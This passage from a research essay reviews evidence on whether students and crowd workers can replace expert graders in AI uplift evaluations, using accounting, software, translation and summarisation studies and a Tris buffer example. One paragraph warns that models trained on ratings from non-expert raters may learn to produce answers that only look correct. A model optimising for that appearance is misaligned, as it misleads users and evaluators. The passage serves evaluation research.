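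Results from economic games played for money are also mixed. Cappelen and colleagues found that students differed from a representative sample in how selfishly they played and how much moral motives mattered to them. Falk and colleagues found similar levels of trust in students and non-students. Fehr and List compared 126 undergraduates with chief executives in a trust game and found that the students were unsuitable substitutes. These games are weak evidence about grading in either direction because they mostly measure preferences, which should not matter in grading.

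A different economics experiment is more relevant because it tested professionals outside their usual surroundings. Shepperd (2018), in *Inferencing into the void*, cites work by Levitt, List and Reiley, who brought experts such as professional poker players into a laboratory to play two-player games. The experts behaved differently there than at work. Shepperd concludes that researchers must consider whether the task and setting, as well as the people, are representative. Someone hired for twenty years of laboratory experience may not use much of it when scoring several hundred answers in an awkward online tool.

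Druckman and Kam make a similar point about persuasion. Arceneaux and Johnson found that political messages had much weaker effects once participants could choose whether to watch them. In that case, the artificial setting seems to have distorted the result more than using students did.

### The same decision, put to managers and students

Trottier and Gordon (2018), in *Students as Surrogates for Managers*, asked whether the differences between students' and professionals' responses would have changed anyone's conclusion. That is closer to what an evaluator needs to know than whether the two groups respond differently, which is what researchers usually ask.

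In one study, 118 Canadian managers, who averaged 26 years of work experience, and 103 business students, who had taken a fourth-year accounting course, considered the same problem. A fictional manager called Fred believes that equipment recorded at $3 million has lost about $300,000 of its value. Accounting rules require him to record the loss, which would reduce the company's reported income. Participants rated how likely he was to record the loss, from 1 to 7. In some versions, Fred's company paid bonuses based on income, and in some he could reverse the loss later if the equipment recovered its value.

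| Version | Managers' average | Students' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, permanent loss | 3.93 | 3.31 | 0.62 |
| Bonus, reversible loss | 5.25 | 5.07 | 0.18 |
| No bonus, permanent loss | 4.83 | 4.18 | 0.65 |
| No bonus, reversible loss | 5.24 | 4.75 | 0.49 |

Students were more sceptical of Fred than professionals were in every version, but both groups thought he was least likely to record a permanent loss when he stood to lose a bonus. Both groups also thought that removing either obstacle would help. Trottier and Gordon conclude that an experimenter using only students would have drawn the same inferences.

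Students seem to reproduce the direction of the effects found in professionals more reliably than their size. With a bonus in place, making the loss reversible raised the managers' rating by 1.32 points and the students' by 1.76, a third more. With a permanent loss, removing the bonus raised the managers' rating by 0.90 points and the students' by 0.87. An uplift study that only tests whether a model helps could tolerate the first discrepancy, but a study that compares the uplift with a numerical threshold might not.

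The gap between students' and professionals' ratings also varied across versions. Students' ratings were 0.48 points lower overall, but adding 0.48 to them would put the second version 0.30 points too high and leave the first and third slightly too low. Some of this variation may be noise, as the evidence that the gap was smaller for reversible losses is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

Part of the gap probably came from the different mix of men and women in the two groups. Women in both groups were more sceptical of Fred than men were, and they made up about half of the students but only a fifth of the managers. Reweighting the students to match the managers' mix raises their average from about 4.35 to 4.65, which removes more than half of the difference. An evaluator who found a gap between a student panel and a professional one could easily mistake the effect of a demographic difference like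 this for an effect of expertise.

Trottier and Gordon also looked for the students who most resembled managers. Students with less than five years of work experience averaged 4.03, those with five to nine years averaged 4.98, and managers averaged 4.85. Students with an A in the course were further from the managers than students with a C, so good grades did not identify the best substitutes. These subgroup results are fragile, as there were only 12 C students. The labels "similar" and "different" also depend on statistical significance, not just the size of the gap, so students in daytime classes count as different from managers with a gap of 0.61, while students who grew up in North America count as similar with a gap of 0.62.

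Another reason for caution is that nobody knows what Fred would have done, so the study can compare opinions but not accuracy. Accuracy matters in grading because a grader's answer can be wrong.

### Task complexity in accounting

Accounting researchers have compared students with practitioners on many kinds of judgement, and the results depend heavily on the task. Trottier and Gordon tabulate 22 earlier studies, mostly from accounting and management, with a few from consumer research. Twelve concluded that students were poor or unsuitable substitutes, and four concluded that they were adequate or good. The other six were inconclusive or found that the answer depended on the circumstances.

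In a 1980 experiment by Ashton and Kramer, 30 auditing undergraduates judged 32 cases about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud, and proved adequate substitutes for auditors. In 1974, Abdel-Khalik had given MBA students and managers 40 lending cases and found the students inadequate substitutes. Both experiments used long series of structured cases, so structure alone doesn't explain the different results. More likely, the auditing students did better because they were judging what their courses had taught them.

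Other comparisons fit this explanation. Mortensen and colleagues tested 58 advanced accounting students and 60 engineering students on classifying items in accounts, and found that the accounting students were good surrogates for accountants. Elliott and colleagues studied investment decisions that required integrating complex information, and found that 42 students late in an MBA were better substitutes for nonprofessional investors than 82 who had recently started one. Because the students were standing in for nonprofessionals, the study does not show that even the advanced students could replace professionals. In production scheduling, Remus found that MBA students were good substitutes for managers. Falessi, Juristo and colleagues report in *Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals* that the undergraduates in Remus's work made costlier and more erratic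 decisions than managers.

Students may still be suitable for a complex task, but they need to know more. Their suitability also depends on the kind of judgement the task requires. Houghton and Hronsky tested 132 advanced accounting students on the meaning of accounting concepts. The students matched practitioners at recognising what a concept meant, but not at the more precise task of quantifying it. Graders have to do both. Noticing that a buffer protocol includes a pH step is recognition, while deciding to deduct three points out of ten for a missing temperature is closer to quantification. I expect students to do better at recognition, although the study did not test grading.

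Rubrics exist largely so that graders can recognize things instead of having to quantify them, and one experiment suggests that this kind of help can work. Hoffman, Joe and Moser asked students in the last week of an auditing course to assess the risk that a company could not stay in business. The students matched experienced auditors only in a setting that constrained how people processed the information. The constraint may have helped the students, or it may have stopped the auditors from using what they knew. The second possibility would be a problem for rubrics, because a student and a professional would agree on the wrong grade if the rubric made the professional ignore a flaw it didn't list.

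The least encouraging studies for using students as graders are about errors. Libby and Frederick, Tubbs, and Nelson each tested what students know about errors in audits or financial statements, with samples of 70, 23 and 112. In all three studies, the students were inadequate substitutes for experienced auditors. Recognising and explaining an error is probably the task in the accounting literature most similar to grading a flawed protocol.

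### What the label "student" hides

If the result depends on how well a person's knowledge matches the task, then whether they are a student matters only as an indirect sign of what they know. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) argues that student status is a poor proxy for ability, because some students are more able than some professionals. Feitelson considers students reasonable participants when a study needs only basic programming and comprehension skills, or compares tools that take little time to learn.

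Course results do not reliably identify able students. Bayman and Mayer had 30 undergraduates teach themselves the programming language BASIC and then tested their understanding of nine common statements. The share who fully understood a statement ranged from 3% to 80%, with a median of 27%, though every student had completed the course successfully. Ma and colleagues tested students at the end of a first year of Java on reference assignment, a basic operation. Only 17% had a consistently workable idea of what it does. Those students tended to do better in the final exam, but many of the others also did well. An evaluator who hires a grader for having passed a biochemistry course similarly risks hiring someone who does not understand the material.

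People at a university can also differ greatly in what they understand. Kahney tested 30 novices and nine teaching assistants, who were more experienced, on recursion, a technique in which a procedure calls itself. Three of the novices really understood it, compared with eight of the teaching assistants. A finding about "students" would be quite different depending on which group the researcher recruited.

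Falessi and colleagues surveyed researchers who run such experiments. After a discussion among 65 of these researchers at a 2014 meeting, the seven authors wrote 14 statements and asked the other attendees to rate them. They analysed the answers of 27 people who had each published more than three experiments. Every expert with an opinion agreed that how suitable students are depends on the context and on the population they represent. That statement is fairly easy to agree with, and the survey measures researchers' beliefs rather than students' performance.

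The experts were less willing to agree that professionals have drawbacks, and two statements failed to win majority support. One was that professionals stray further from the method the experimenter wants them to use. It was based partly on one author's experience that students followed instructions more closely, perhaps because of the unspoken authority of the classroom or because they were keen to learn something new. If that is true of graders, students might apply a rubric more literally than professionals, which would help when the rubric is complete but hurt when it leaves something out.

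Critics replied that Falessi and colleagues had overstated how hard it is to use professionals. At one company, only 4 of the 12 professionals who had agreed to take part in an experiment turned up. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018) say in *The Price of Using Students* that almost everyone turned up for their own experiments, because they paid the employers and ran the sessions during working hours. Shepperd mentions a series of experiments with more than 400 professionals. There are far fewer virologists than software developers, so an evaluator of biological risks could not simply copy this approach, but it suggests that some of the shortage is due to limited budgets.

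The critics also questioned some of the evidence that students perform like professionals. Höst and colleagues had found only minor differences when final-year students and professionals judged which factors affect how long a software project takes. Sjøberg and Bergersen point out that these were subjective judgements, which depend less on skill than performing a task does. They also note that small samples from two overlapping groups will sometimes match by chance. Lenarduzzi, Dieste and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Methodology for Participant Selection in Software Engineering Experiments*, describe a similar match between crowd workers' and more experienced programmers' ratings of the relevance of code snippets. Grading falls somewhere between subjective judgement and performance, because a grade is a judgement that can be wrong.

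Both sides agree that researchers should describe participants by something better than their job. Falessi and colleagues propose asking whether a person's experience is real, relevant and recent. Sjøberg and Bergersen doubt that experience is enough. Across their studies, experience had a correlation of about 0.30 with performance and accounted for about 9% of the variation. A long career is therefore weak evidence that a particular professional will do a particular task well. Sjøberg and Bergersen prefer to give everyone a short test beforehand and use the results to adjust for differences in skill. For graders, the equivalent would be to have both students and professionals grade a few answers with known reference grades.

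### Finding faults in documents and code

Some software experiments are quite similar to grading, because participants read somebody else's work and look for faults. Porter and colleagues compared ways of inspecting software requirements, the documents that set out what a program should do, first with students and later with professionals. Falessi and colleagues report that guiding readers with specific scenarios raised the share of faults they found from 35% to 51% among students, and from 21% to 38% among professionals.

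The effects are almost identical, at 16 and 17 percentage points, but the students' levels are 13 or 14 points higher than the professionals'. This is the pattern in which c is zero and the gap between the groups is constant. In relative terms, however, the professionals improved by 81% and the students by 46%, so an evaluator who reported uplift as a ratio would not have found the groups interchangeable.

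Other inspection experiments had different results. McMeekin and colleagues found that professionals did significantly better than students with three reading techniques, including one that used a checklist. A checklist is similar to a simple rubric, but it did not close the gap. Ciolkowski pooled 21 runs of experiments on perspective-based reading, in which each reader inspects a document from the point of view of someone who will have to use it. Professionals found more faults this way than with a checklist or no method, but students showed no consistent benefit. One explanation is that the professionals held the roles that the students had to imagine. Graders face a similar demand when they judge whether a protocol would work in the lab, and a student with no lab experience would have to guess.

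Sometimes an effect even changes direction. In experiments that Sjøberg and Bergersen cite, pair programming helped junior developers and hindered senior ones. Certain standard software designs mostly hindered students but mostly helped the most experienced and knowledgeable professionals. In the formula, c is large enough to turn a positive effect into a negative one. An evaluator with only student data would recommend the wrong option and could not tell from those data that it was wrong.

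In a more recent study, students did better than professionals. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 computer science undergraduates with 42 professionals from two multinational companies. Both groups tried to fix bugs that the researchers had planted in the same Java version of Pac-Man, without using AI. The students fixed 55% of their bugs on average, and the professionals fixed 28%.

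Romano and colleagues took the data from two separate studies, one on personality and one on mindfulness training, and the conditions favoured the students. The students had attended two training sessions on fixing bugs and were on their fifth experimental session, whereas the professionals were on their first. The students earned bonus marks for taking part, while the professionals received no reward. The professionals were also interrupted three times by messages, written as if from a customer or project manager, asking whether they had finished.

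The percentages also exaggerate the difference, because students had 40 minutes for four bugs, while professionals had 45 minutes for the same four and two more. The students fixed about 2.2 bugs each and the professionals 1.7. If all the bugs the professionals fixed had been among the first four, they would have scored 42% on those four, which is much closer to the students' score but still lower.

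The students did significantly better than the professionals at two of the three offices, where staff averaged about seven and ten years in the job. At the third, where staff averaged two and a half years and a larger share had master's degrees, the two groups did not differ significantly. Only 11 people took part there, so the comparison is weak. Still, there is no evidence here that more years of work made people better at the task.

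This suggests that recent practice at a narrow task can outweigh years of general experience, but I would not conclude that students are better at fixing bugs than professionals. An experiment by Salman and colleagues also suggests that practice matters. Students and professionals performed similarly when both used an unfamiliar programming method, and differed more when the professionals worked in their usual way.

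### Which conditions hold for grading

Students were the best substitutes for professionals when the researcher wanted to measure the difference between conditions rather than an absolute score. Evaluations that compare a model's score with a fixed threshold, including many of the tests in model reports, need the absolute score. An uplift study measures a difference, so students can be suitable graders if they misjudge assisted and unassisted plans by the same amount. The evaluator has to check this, because the two kinds of plan may differ in ways that mislead students, such as length and polish.

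Students also did well when their courses had covered what the task required. In grading, their courses may cover some points on a rubric and not others, even within one answer. A chemistry undergraduate can work out that a litre of 50 millimolar Tris buffer needs 6.06 grams of Tris. The same student may have read that the pH of Tris depends on temperature without realising how much trouble that causes. An evaluator could therefore sort the points on a rubric by the knowledge they require, and give students only those within their training. The accounting results on errors suggest being strict about which points count as within their training.

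Structure helped in some experiments, and a good rubric provides a lot of it. If the rubric for the buffer says "sets the pH with hydrochloric acid at the temperature of use", a student only has to look for an acid and a temperature. But a model may propose a different buffer or a different order of steps, and then someone has to decide whether the change works. The rubric can list only the alternatives its writers thought of. For any others, the student has to make the kind of judgement for which experience seems to matter most.

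Practice is the easiest condition for evaluators to create. They can have students grade answers that professionals have already graded, show them their mistakes, and keep only those who improve. However, Romano's students practised the same kind of task they later performed, which was fixing bugs. Grading a plan that involves a pathogen differs much more from practising on buffer protocols. Practising on hazardous answers would reduce that difference, but only students already vetted to see those answers could do it.

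## What happens when crowds, students and experts rate the same work

Researchers in several fields have asked crowd workers or students to rate items that experts also rated. These tasks are closer to grading than bug fixing or equipment valuation are, because the raters judge somebody else's work. The items were harmless, ranging from newspaper headlines to translated news stories. Crowd workers and students did well when any careful reader could see the answer, but worse when they needed knowledge they lacked, and sometimes when they only needed to look something up.

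### Labels that any careful reader can give

The best-known evidence in favour of crowds comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). The researchers used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to collect ten labels per item on five language tasks that already had expert labels. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
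|---|---|---|
| Rate how similar two words are | Correlation of 0.952 with the reference | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 94% correct | None for this version of the task |
| Choose the right meaning of "president" | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |
| Rate headlines for six emotions | Average correlation of 0.669 with experts | 0.576 for a single expert |

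On the "president" task, the workers' majority vote disagreed with the expert label only once. In that case, the expert had wrongly labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against it.

The emotion ratings show how much of this success came from averaging. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.417 with the experts', well below a single expert's 0.576. (Correlation would not reveal workers who rated every headline too high.) On average, it took four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell slightly short (0.689 against 0.711). Averaging cancels errors that differ from worker to worker, but not errors they share. The four-to-one ratio therefore describes this set of headlines, and an evaluator could not use it to decide how many students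 to hire.

In all five tasks, the workers had what they needed on the screen or knew it as English speakers. Checking whether "6.06 grams" appears in a buffer protocol is a similar task, but deciding whether it matters that the protocol gives no temperature requires knowledge that is neither on the screen nor gained from speaking English.

### Applying somebody else's definition

Political scientists often sort texts using a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules much like a rubric. Raters who know the subject well may still misapply the rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean recreated yes-or-no tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. They gave the same codebooks to 165 crowd workers and 13 language models.

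The reference coders were the study's three authors, PhD students with training in political science, who worked independently and did not discuss hard cases. Where they could compare their labels with those of the original coders or subject specialists, they found no systematic sign that they disagreed with those people more than with each other. But the study still measures how closely a crowd matches graduate students rather than professionals.

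Crowd workers agreed with the students at an average alpha of 0.199, and language models at 0.329. The models were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 studies. The clearest exception was a task about whether news items portrayed Western dysfunction, where the crowd reached 0.432 and the models 0.215. These figures are low partly because, for half of the sample, Nakamura and colleagues chose texts on which the models disagreed. The crowd figures are also for individual workers, whereas Snow and colleagues combined ten workers' ratings. A majority vote would probably have brought the crowd closer to the students.

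Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and gave the old and new versions to different workers. With the new version, agreement among the workers (alpha) rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17). An evaluator who improves a rubric may therefore mistake greater agreement among students for greater accuracy. However, only 10 workers used the old version and 12 used the new one, so a real gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

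The researchers also looked at what distinguishes good crowd workers. Education, political knowledge and following the news seemed to help slightly, but none of them reliably predicted agreement with the students once the analysis controlled for which task each worker had. This evidence is weak because each task had about 11 workers, but it fits the earlier finding that a degree or a good course mark is a poor predictor of whether someone can do a specific task.

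### Checking a summary against its source

A person rating a news summary for accuracy needs no specialist knowledge, because the article contains all the facts. The work is in going back to it. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, reanalysed SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote from 100 news articles. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

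- coherence, or whether the sentences build on each other
- consistency, or whether the summary is faithful to the article
- fluency, or whether each sentence is well formed
- relevance, or whether the summary keeps the important content

Haldar and colleagues compared the crowd's median rating with the experts' median, and did the same for two language models. To see how well an expert would do, they also compared each expert with the other two. The figures are alphas.

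| Criterion | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Alpha can be negative simply because raters use different parts of the scale, so the crowd's −0.35 on consistency doesn't have to mean that the workers preferred inaccurate summaries. The experts gave about 90% of the summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, while the crowd's scores were more spread out, with 4 the most common. If experts gave every summary a 5 and the crowd gave every summary a 4, alpha would be about −1, even though nobody had ranked a bad summary above a good one. Something similar happened with Gemma's fluency scores, which had an alpha of −0.38 even though, before rounding, they had a modest positive rank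 correlation of 0.25 with the experts' scores.

On relevance, the crowd and the experts gave similar average scores, so a difference in strictness can't explain the alpha of 0.06. They disagreed about which summaries contained the important content. A single expert did much better, with an alpha of 0.42.

The crowd also hardly distinguished between the criteria. Haldar and colleagues calculated alpha between each pair of criteria within each group, where a high value means the group scored both criteria alike. The average was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. Workers who liked a summary apparently tended to like everything about it. A rubric with separate lines for accuracy and clarity yields separate scores only if the grader can judge the two separately.

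Agreement among the crowd workers did not reveal these problems. SummEval reported an alpha of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round, so an evaluator relying on those figures would have picked the crowd. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings.

One of the SummEval articles is about the football pundit Paul Merson mocking Andros Townsend, whom Tottenham had brought on with seven minutes left of a goalless draw. In one system's summary, Merson was the player brought on and Townsend scored in the 89th minute. All three experts gave the summary a 1 for consistency. Anyone could have caught the errors by rereading the article, so the crowd's poor agreement may be due as much to a lack of effort as to a lack of ability. Workers paid by the item have little reason to reread. Students working under supervision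 might do better, but SummEval included no students.

### Deciding what somebody else needs

To test search engines, researchers ask people to judge whether each document is relevant to a query, but these judges may not know what would be useful to the person who wrote it. In *Relevance assessment* (2008), Bailey, Craswell and colleagues compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges were experts in the task who had also written the queries, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't written them, and "bronze" judges were not experts and hadn't written the queries.

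The three groups had low agreement on individual documents. The choice of judge also had small but consistent effects on the systems' scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace experts, because their ratings changed how the systems compared with one another.

Earlier results had been more reassuring. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems, researchers had found that different judges agreed weakly but still put the systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes the same pattern in a newer TREC test, for which two additional people judged every topic. Rankings can stay stable despite poor agreement because each system's score averages many judgements, so disagreements that are unrelated to which system found a document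 affect all the systems about equally. Bailey's bronze judges seem to have differed from the experts in ways that favoured some systems over others.

Disagreement among judges can leave the ranking of systems stable when the systems are far apart in quality, but it becomes a serious problem once they are all good. In the 2025 work, the researchers also scored the human judges as if they were search systems, using a 0-to-1 measure of how well the top ten results are ordered. They put a reasonable upper bound at about 0.81, because people disagree about the right order. The best systems had reached the point where the test could no longer distinguish them from the human judges.

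TREC's organisers found one practical remedy. In 2007, staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, judged documents for one of the tests. They were unavailable in 2008, so the test's participants had to do the judging. The *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (2008) explains that the 2007 data indicated these outsiders needed extra material to match the insiders. The organisers had taken the 2008 queries from emails to CSIRO, so they could show the judges the agency's final response to each one. This is much like giving a student grader a model answer, which Ackerman and colleagues avoided for security reasons in their pilot on bacterial threats.

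Experts also make mistakes that outsiders can help find. In a later comparison, gold judges reviewed documents that they had rejected but bronze judges had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant.

### Stories, films and a mousetrap

Psychologists who study creativity usually ask experts to rate poems, stories or designs using their own idea of what is creative, without a rubric or discussion. Novices who rate the same way have no rubric to help them, so any difference in knowledge should show clearly. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed the research and concluded that novices may be poor raters of creative work. They suggested "quasi-experts", who have more experience than novices but no recognised standing in the field, as a possible compromise.

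How closely novices' ratings match experts' depends on the kind of work. For short stories by students, novices' average ratings differed only slightly from experts'. But the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.71, and novices agreed with one another much less than experts did. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have missed most of this disagreement. Novices with a talent for writing did better, and their ratings correlated strongly with experts'.

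Plucker and colleagues found a similar gradient with films. Professional critics' ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of Internet Movie Database users, many of whom presumably watch a lot of films, but at only 0.43 with those of college students who had no particular experience of film.

Baer, Cropley and Reiter-Palmon (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, tested quasi-experts as raters of short stories and of a mousetrap design. Quasi-experts seemed suitable for rating the stories, whatever their experience, but the results were mixed for quasi-experts in engineering who rated the mousetrap. This may be because most educated people have read many stories, while few have had to work out from a drawing whether a mechanism would function. A laboratory protocol is more like the mousetrap, since it works or fails for reasons that may not be visible on the page.

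This research is an imperfect guide to grading because there is no independent test of whether a story is creative, so the experts' opinion serves as the definition. A novice who disagrees with them has different, perhaps worse, taste, but hasn't made the kind of mistake a grader makes by passing an unworkable protocol.

### Translation and the problem of good work

Translation is the best-documented case of cheap raters giving misleading results. A translation, like a protocol, can read well and still be wrong, and only someone with the relevant knowledge can tell.

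In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared ten German translations of the same English news stories (seven by machines, three by people) and ten English translations of Chinese stories (eight by machines, two by people). Crowd workers and professional translators rated each passage on the same 0-to-6 scale. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found and its severity, and Freitag and colleagues used these marks as their highest standard. The table gives six of the ten German translations.

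| German translation | Crowd | Professionals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.30 |
| Human P | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Tencent (machine) | 5.06 | 3.77 | 1.29 |
| Online-A (machine) | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

The crowd rated all ten translations more leniently than the experts did, and was far more lenient towards the bad ones. Its scores were 1.04 points higher on average. Subtracting 1.04 from every crowd score would leave Human B 0.89 points too low and Online-A 0.49 points too high.

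The problem remains when we compare differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. The professionals rated Human B 1.84 points above Online-A, and the crowd rated it 0.46 points above. If the two had been plans written with and without a model's help, the crowd would have reported a quarter of the uplift that the professionals saw.

The crowd ranked the German translations in roughly the right order but did much worse with the Chinese ones. Professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, whereas the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. The crowd's average ratings for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so small errors could easily change the order. Each passage had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. More crowd workers would have reduced the noise, but would not have removed the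 leniency towards bad translations.

Linguists produced Human P's translation by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. Professionals recognised that it was still correct and ranked it above every machine translation. The crowd ranked it below two of them, which Freitag and colleagues attribute to a preference for literal translations that are easy to rate. Student graders could likewise mark down a model that reached a laboratory goal by an unusual but sound route, and the evaluation would then understate what the model can do.

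Freitag and colleagues also checked the official human ratings from the translation competition that had supplied the texts. Crowd workers rated the translations from Chinese, and their ranking correlated negatively with the ranking based on the professionals' error counts. The workers had compared each translation with a reference translation instead of reading the Chinese, which may partly explain the disagreement. Many automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ranking more closely than the crowd did.

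Crowd workers were already known to be lenient. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did for both fluency and accuracy, in every language pair. The crowd workers also corrected very little when they could edit.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives two reasons to discount earlier findings that crowd workers are good enough at rating translations. Those studies evaluated older systems that made cruder mistakes, and they often compared crowd workers with developers of translation software, most of whom are not professional translators. Freitag and colleagues similarly argue that inexperienced raters can provide a useful signal when translations are poor, but that noise and bias may obscure that signal as quality improves.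 Evaluators should therefore be wary of relying on a study in which students graded an older model accurately.

### Why fluency and length mislead

The errors that professionals marked in the Chinese translations help explain what went wrong. Machine translations received almost the same penalty per passage as human ones for fluency errors, such as bad grammar (0.59 points versus 0.54), but about 50% more for accuracy errors, such as mistranslation (3.75 versus 2.44). A rater who judged mainly by how the English read would have had very little basis for telling the two apart.

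People who write about a subject they don't understand often misuse terms slightly and put steps in a strange order, so a reader who can't check the content can reasonably judge it partly by its fluency. Fluency is a weaker sign of accuracy in text from language models, because they write equally well about things they get right and things they get wrong.

Suppose a model explains how to make the Tris buffer in clear numbered steps, gives a reason for each, and tells the reader to reach pH 7.5 by slowly adding sodium hydroxide. A layperson sees a careful answer that names a reagent, but a chemist sees that it can't work, because dissolved Tris is already too alkaline and sodium hydroxide makes it more so. A student with the rubric, which specifies hydrochloric acid, would notice the mismatch. Without the rubric, the student would need to know some chemistry, and the good explanation would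 make them less likely to stop and question the reagent.

Length also misleads graders, because a longer answer makes more claims and a grader who cannot recognise the false ones may give credit for them all. In an invented example, one answer makes 10 claims, of which 1 is wrong, and another makes 20, of which 8 are wrong. An expert who adds a point for each correct claim and subtracts one for each error scores the answers 8 and 4. A layperson who finds every claim plausible scores them 10 and 20, and so ranks the worse answer first.

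Long texts are also harder to judge consistently. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features of a text, including rare words and ambiguous pronouns, and only length had a statistically significant association with disagreement among the three PhD students. This supports only part of the argument, because it shows that careful readers disagree more about longer texts, not that longer texts impress them. But a tired grader could easily skim parts of a 3,000-token protocol.

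If the assisted answers in an uplift study are longer, as they were in OpenAI's, a student grader who rewards length and polish would overstate the model's effect. The same student might also understate the effect, as the translation crowd would have done, by grading bad unassisted plans too generously. The direction of the error would depend on how the assisted and unassisted plans differ, and the evaluator may not know that until a professional has graded some of them.

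Training could make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers. If the raters can't check the facts, a model may get as much reward for an answer that only looks right as for one that is right. Over time, it would become better at producing the features that raters mistake for accuracy.

### Grading answers from AI assistants

Most of these comparisons used short texts or old systems. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to grade something closer to a modern evaluation. Their test, *HumanAgencyBench*, measures whether AI assistants support people's ability to run their own lives, for instance by correcting misinformation or helping students think for themselves. 468 workers graded 900 replies, with about five workers per reply. The workers had nearly the same instructions as the autograder, OpenAI's o3 model, and had to explain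 any problems they found.

The workers didn't agree much. Comparing each worker's ratings with the average of the others gave an alpha of 0.32, while comparing the ratings of o3, the autograder, with the workers' average gave 0.58. The autograder therefore predicted the crowd's opinion better than a typical worker did, but this doesn't show that its ratings were right. If the workers tended to overrate confident writing, an autograder that did the same would have matched them well.

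Sturgeon and colleagues read some of the replies that o3 and the workers disagreed about, and tended to agree with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each reply. However, Sturgeon and colleagues designed the test, so they may have been inclined to interpret the replies in line with their own rubrics.

Applying one of those rubrics can require subject knowledge. The rubric covers cases where a student wants guidance on a problem but not the answer. The assistant starts with 10 points and loses 7 for giving the final answer, which almost anyone can spot. It loses 4 for leaving out background the student needs. If the student asks why adding variables to a regression lowers its adjusted R-squared, only a grader who knows some statistics can tell what is missing.

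Sturgeon and colleagues would like future studies to include evaluators with relevant expertise, such as professional teachers for the tutoring replies. Their study had none, so it can't show how far the crowd's average was from an expert's grade. RAND's study of biology answers did include experts.

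## What a rubric leaves to the grader in biology and chemistry

Someone grading a laboratory protocol has to notice which items are present, judge whether they are correct, notice what is missing, and judge whether the whole procedure would work. A good rubric makes it easy to see that an item is present, but its writer cannot foresee every procedure that would or wouldn't work. In biology, the few direct comparisons between nonexpert and expert graders mostly concern whether items are present and correct. There seem to be no such comparisons in chemistry.

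### One buffer, four acts

The buffer rubric gives three points for the mass of Tris, two for dissolving it, three for setting the pH with hydrochloric acid, and two for topping up. Checking that an item is present takes only careful reading, but unfamiliar wording can make it harder. A protocol that ends with "q.s. to 1 L" includes the topping up, because "q.s." means "add as much as needed", but a grader who has never seen the abbreviation may mark the step absent. Errors like this make untrained graders too harsh, whereas the translation crowd was too lenient. The rubric's writer can prevent many of these errors by listing synonyms.

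A grader needs some chemistry to judge an answer that departs from the rubric's wording. Suppose the answer starts with 50 millilitres of a 1 molar Tris solution instead of the rubric's 6.06 grams of powder. The solution contains 0.05 moles of Tris, and a mole weighs 121.1 grams, so the amount is the same. A first-year chemistry student could work this out, but someone with no chemistry would look for "6.06", fail to find it, and probably withhold the points.

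A missing item is easy to notice if the rubric has a line for it, and much harder if the rubric's writer took the item for granted. Suppliers sell Tris both as a base and as a hydrochloride, a salt that already contains acid, and 6.06 grams is the right mass only for the base. An answer that just calls for "Tris" leaves the reader to guess which form to use. No line in the rubric covers this, but a chemist who has picked up the wrong bottle before may well notice the omission.

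Outsiders can also see that something is missing without seeing why it matters. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. A model developer and a domain expert both noted that the answer lacked crucial information, but only the expert identified an error of chronology, because the answer left out the main early test, from which most of the lessons had come. This single example doesn't show how often such differences occur. A good checklist can help experts as well as students. In a later trial, 10 scientists assessed answers about their own papers, and a list of 20 error patterns seemed to help them find errors they had overlooked.

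Judging the whole procedure is the hardest act to put into a rubric. The two invented answers below both use Tris hydrochloride.

| Step | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh out Tris hydrochloride | 6.06 g | 7.88 g |
| Dissolve in water | 800 ml | 800 ml |
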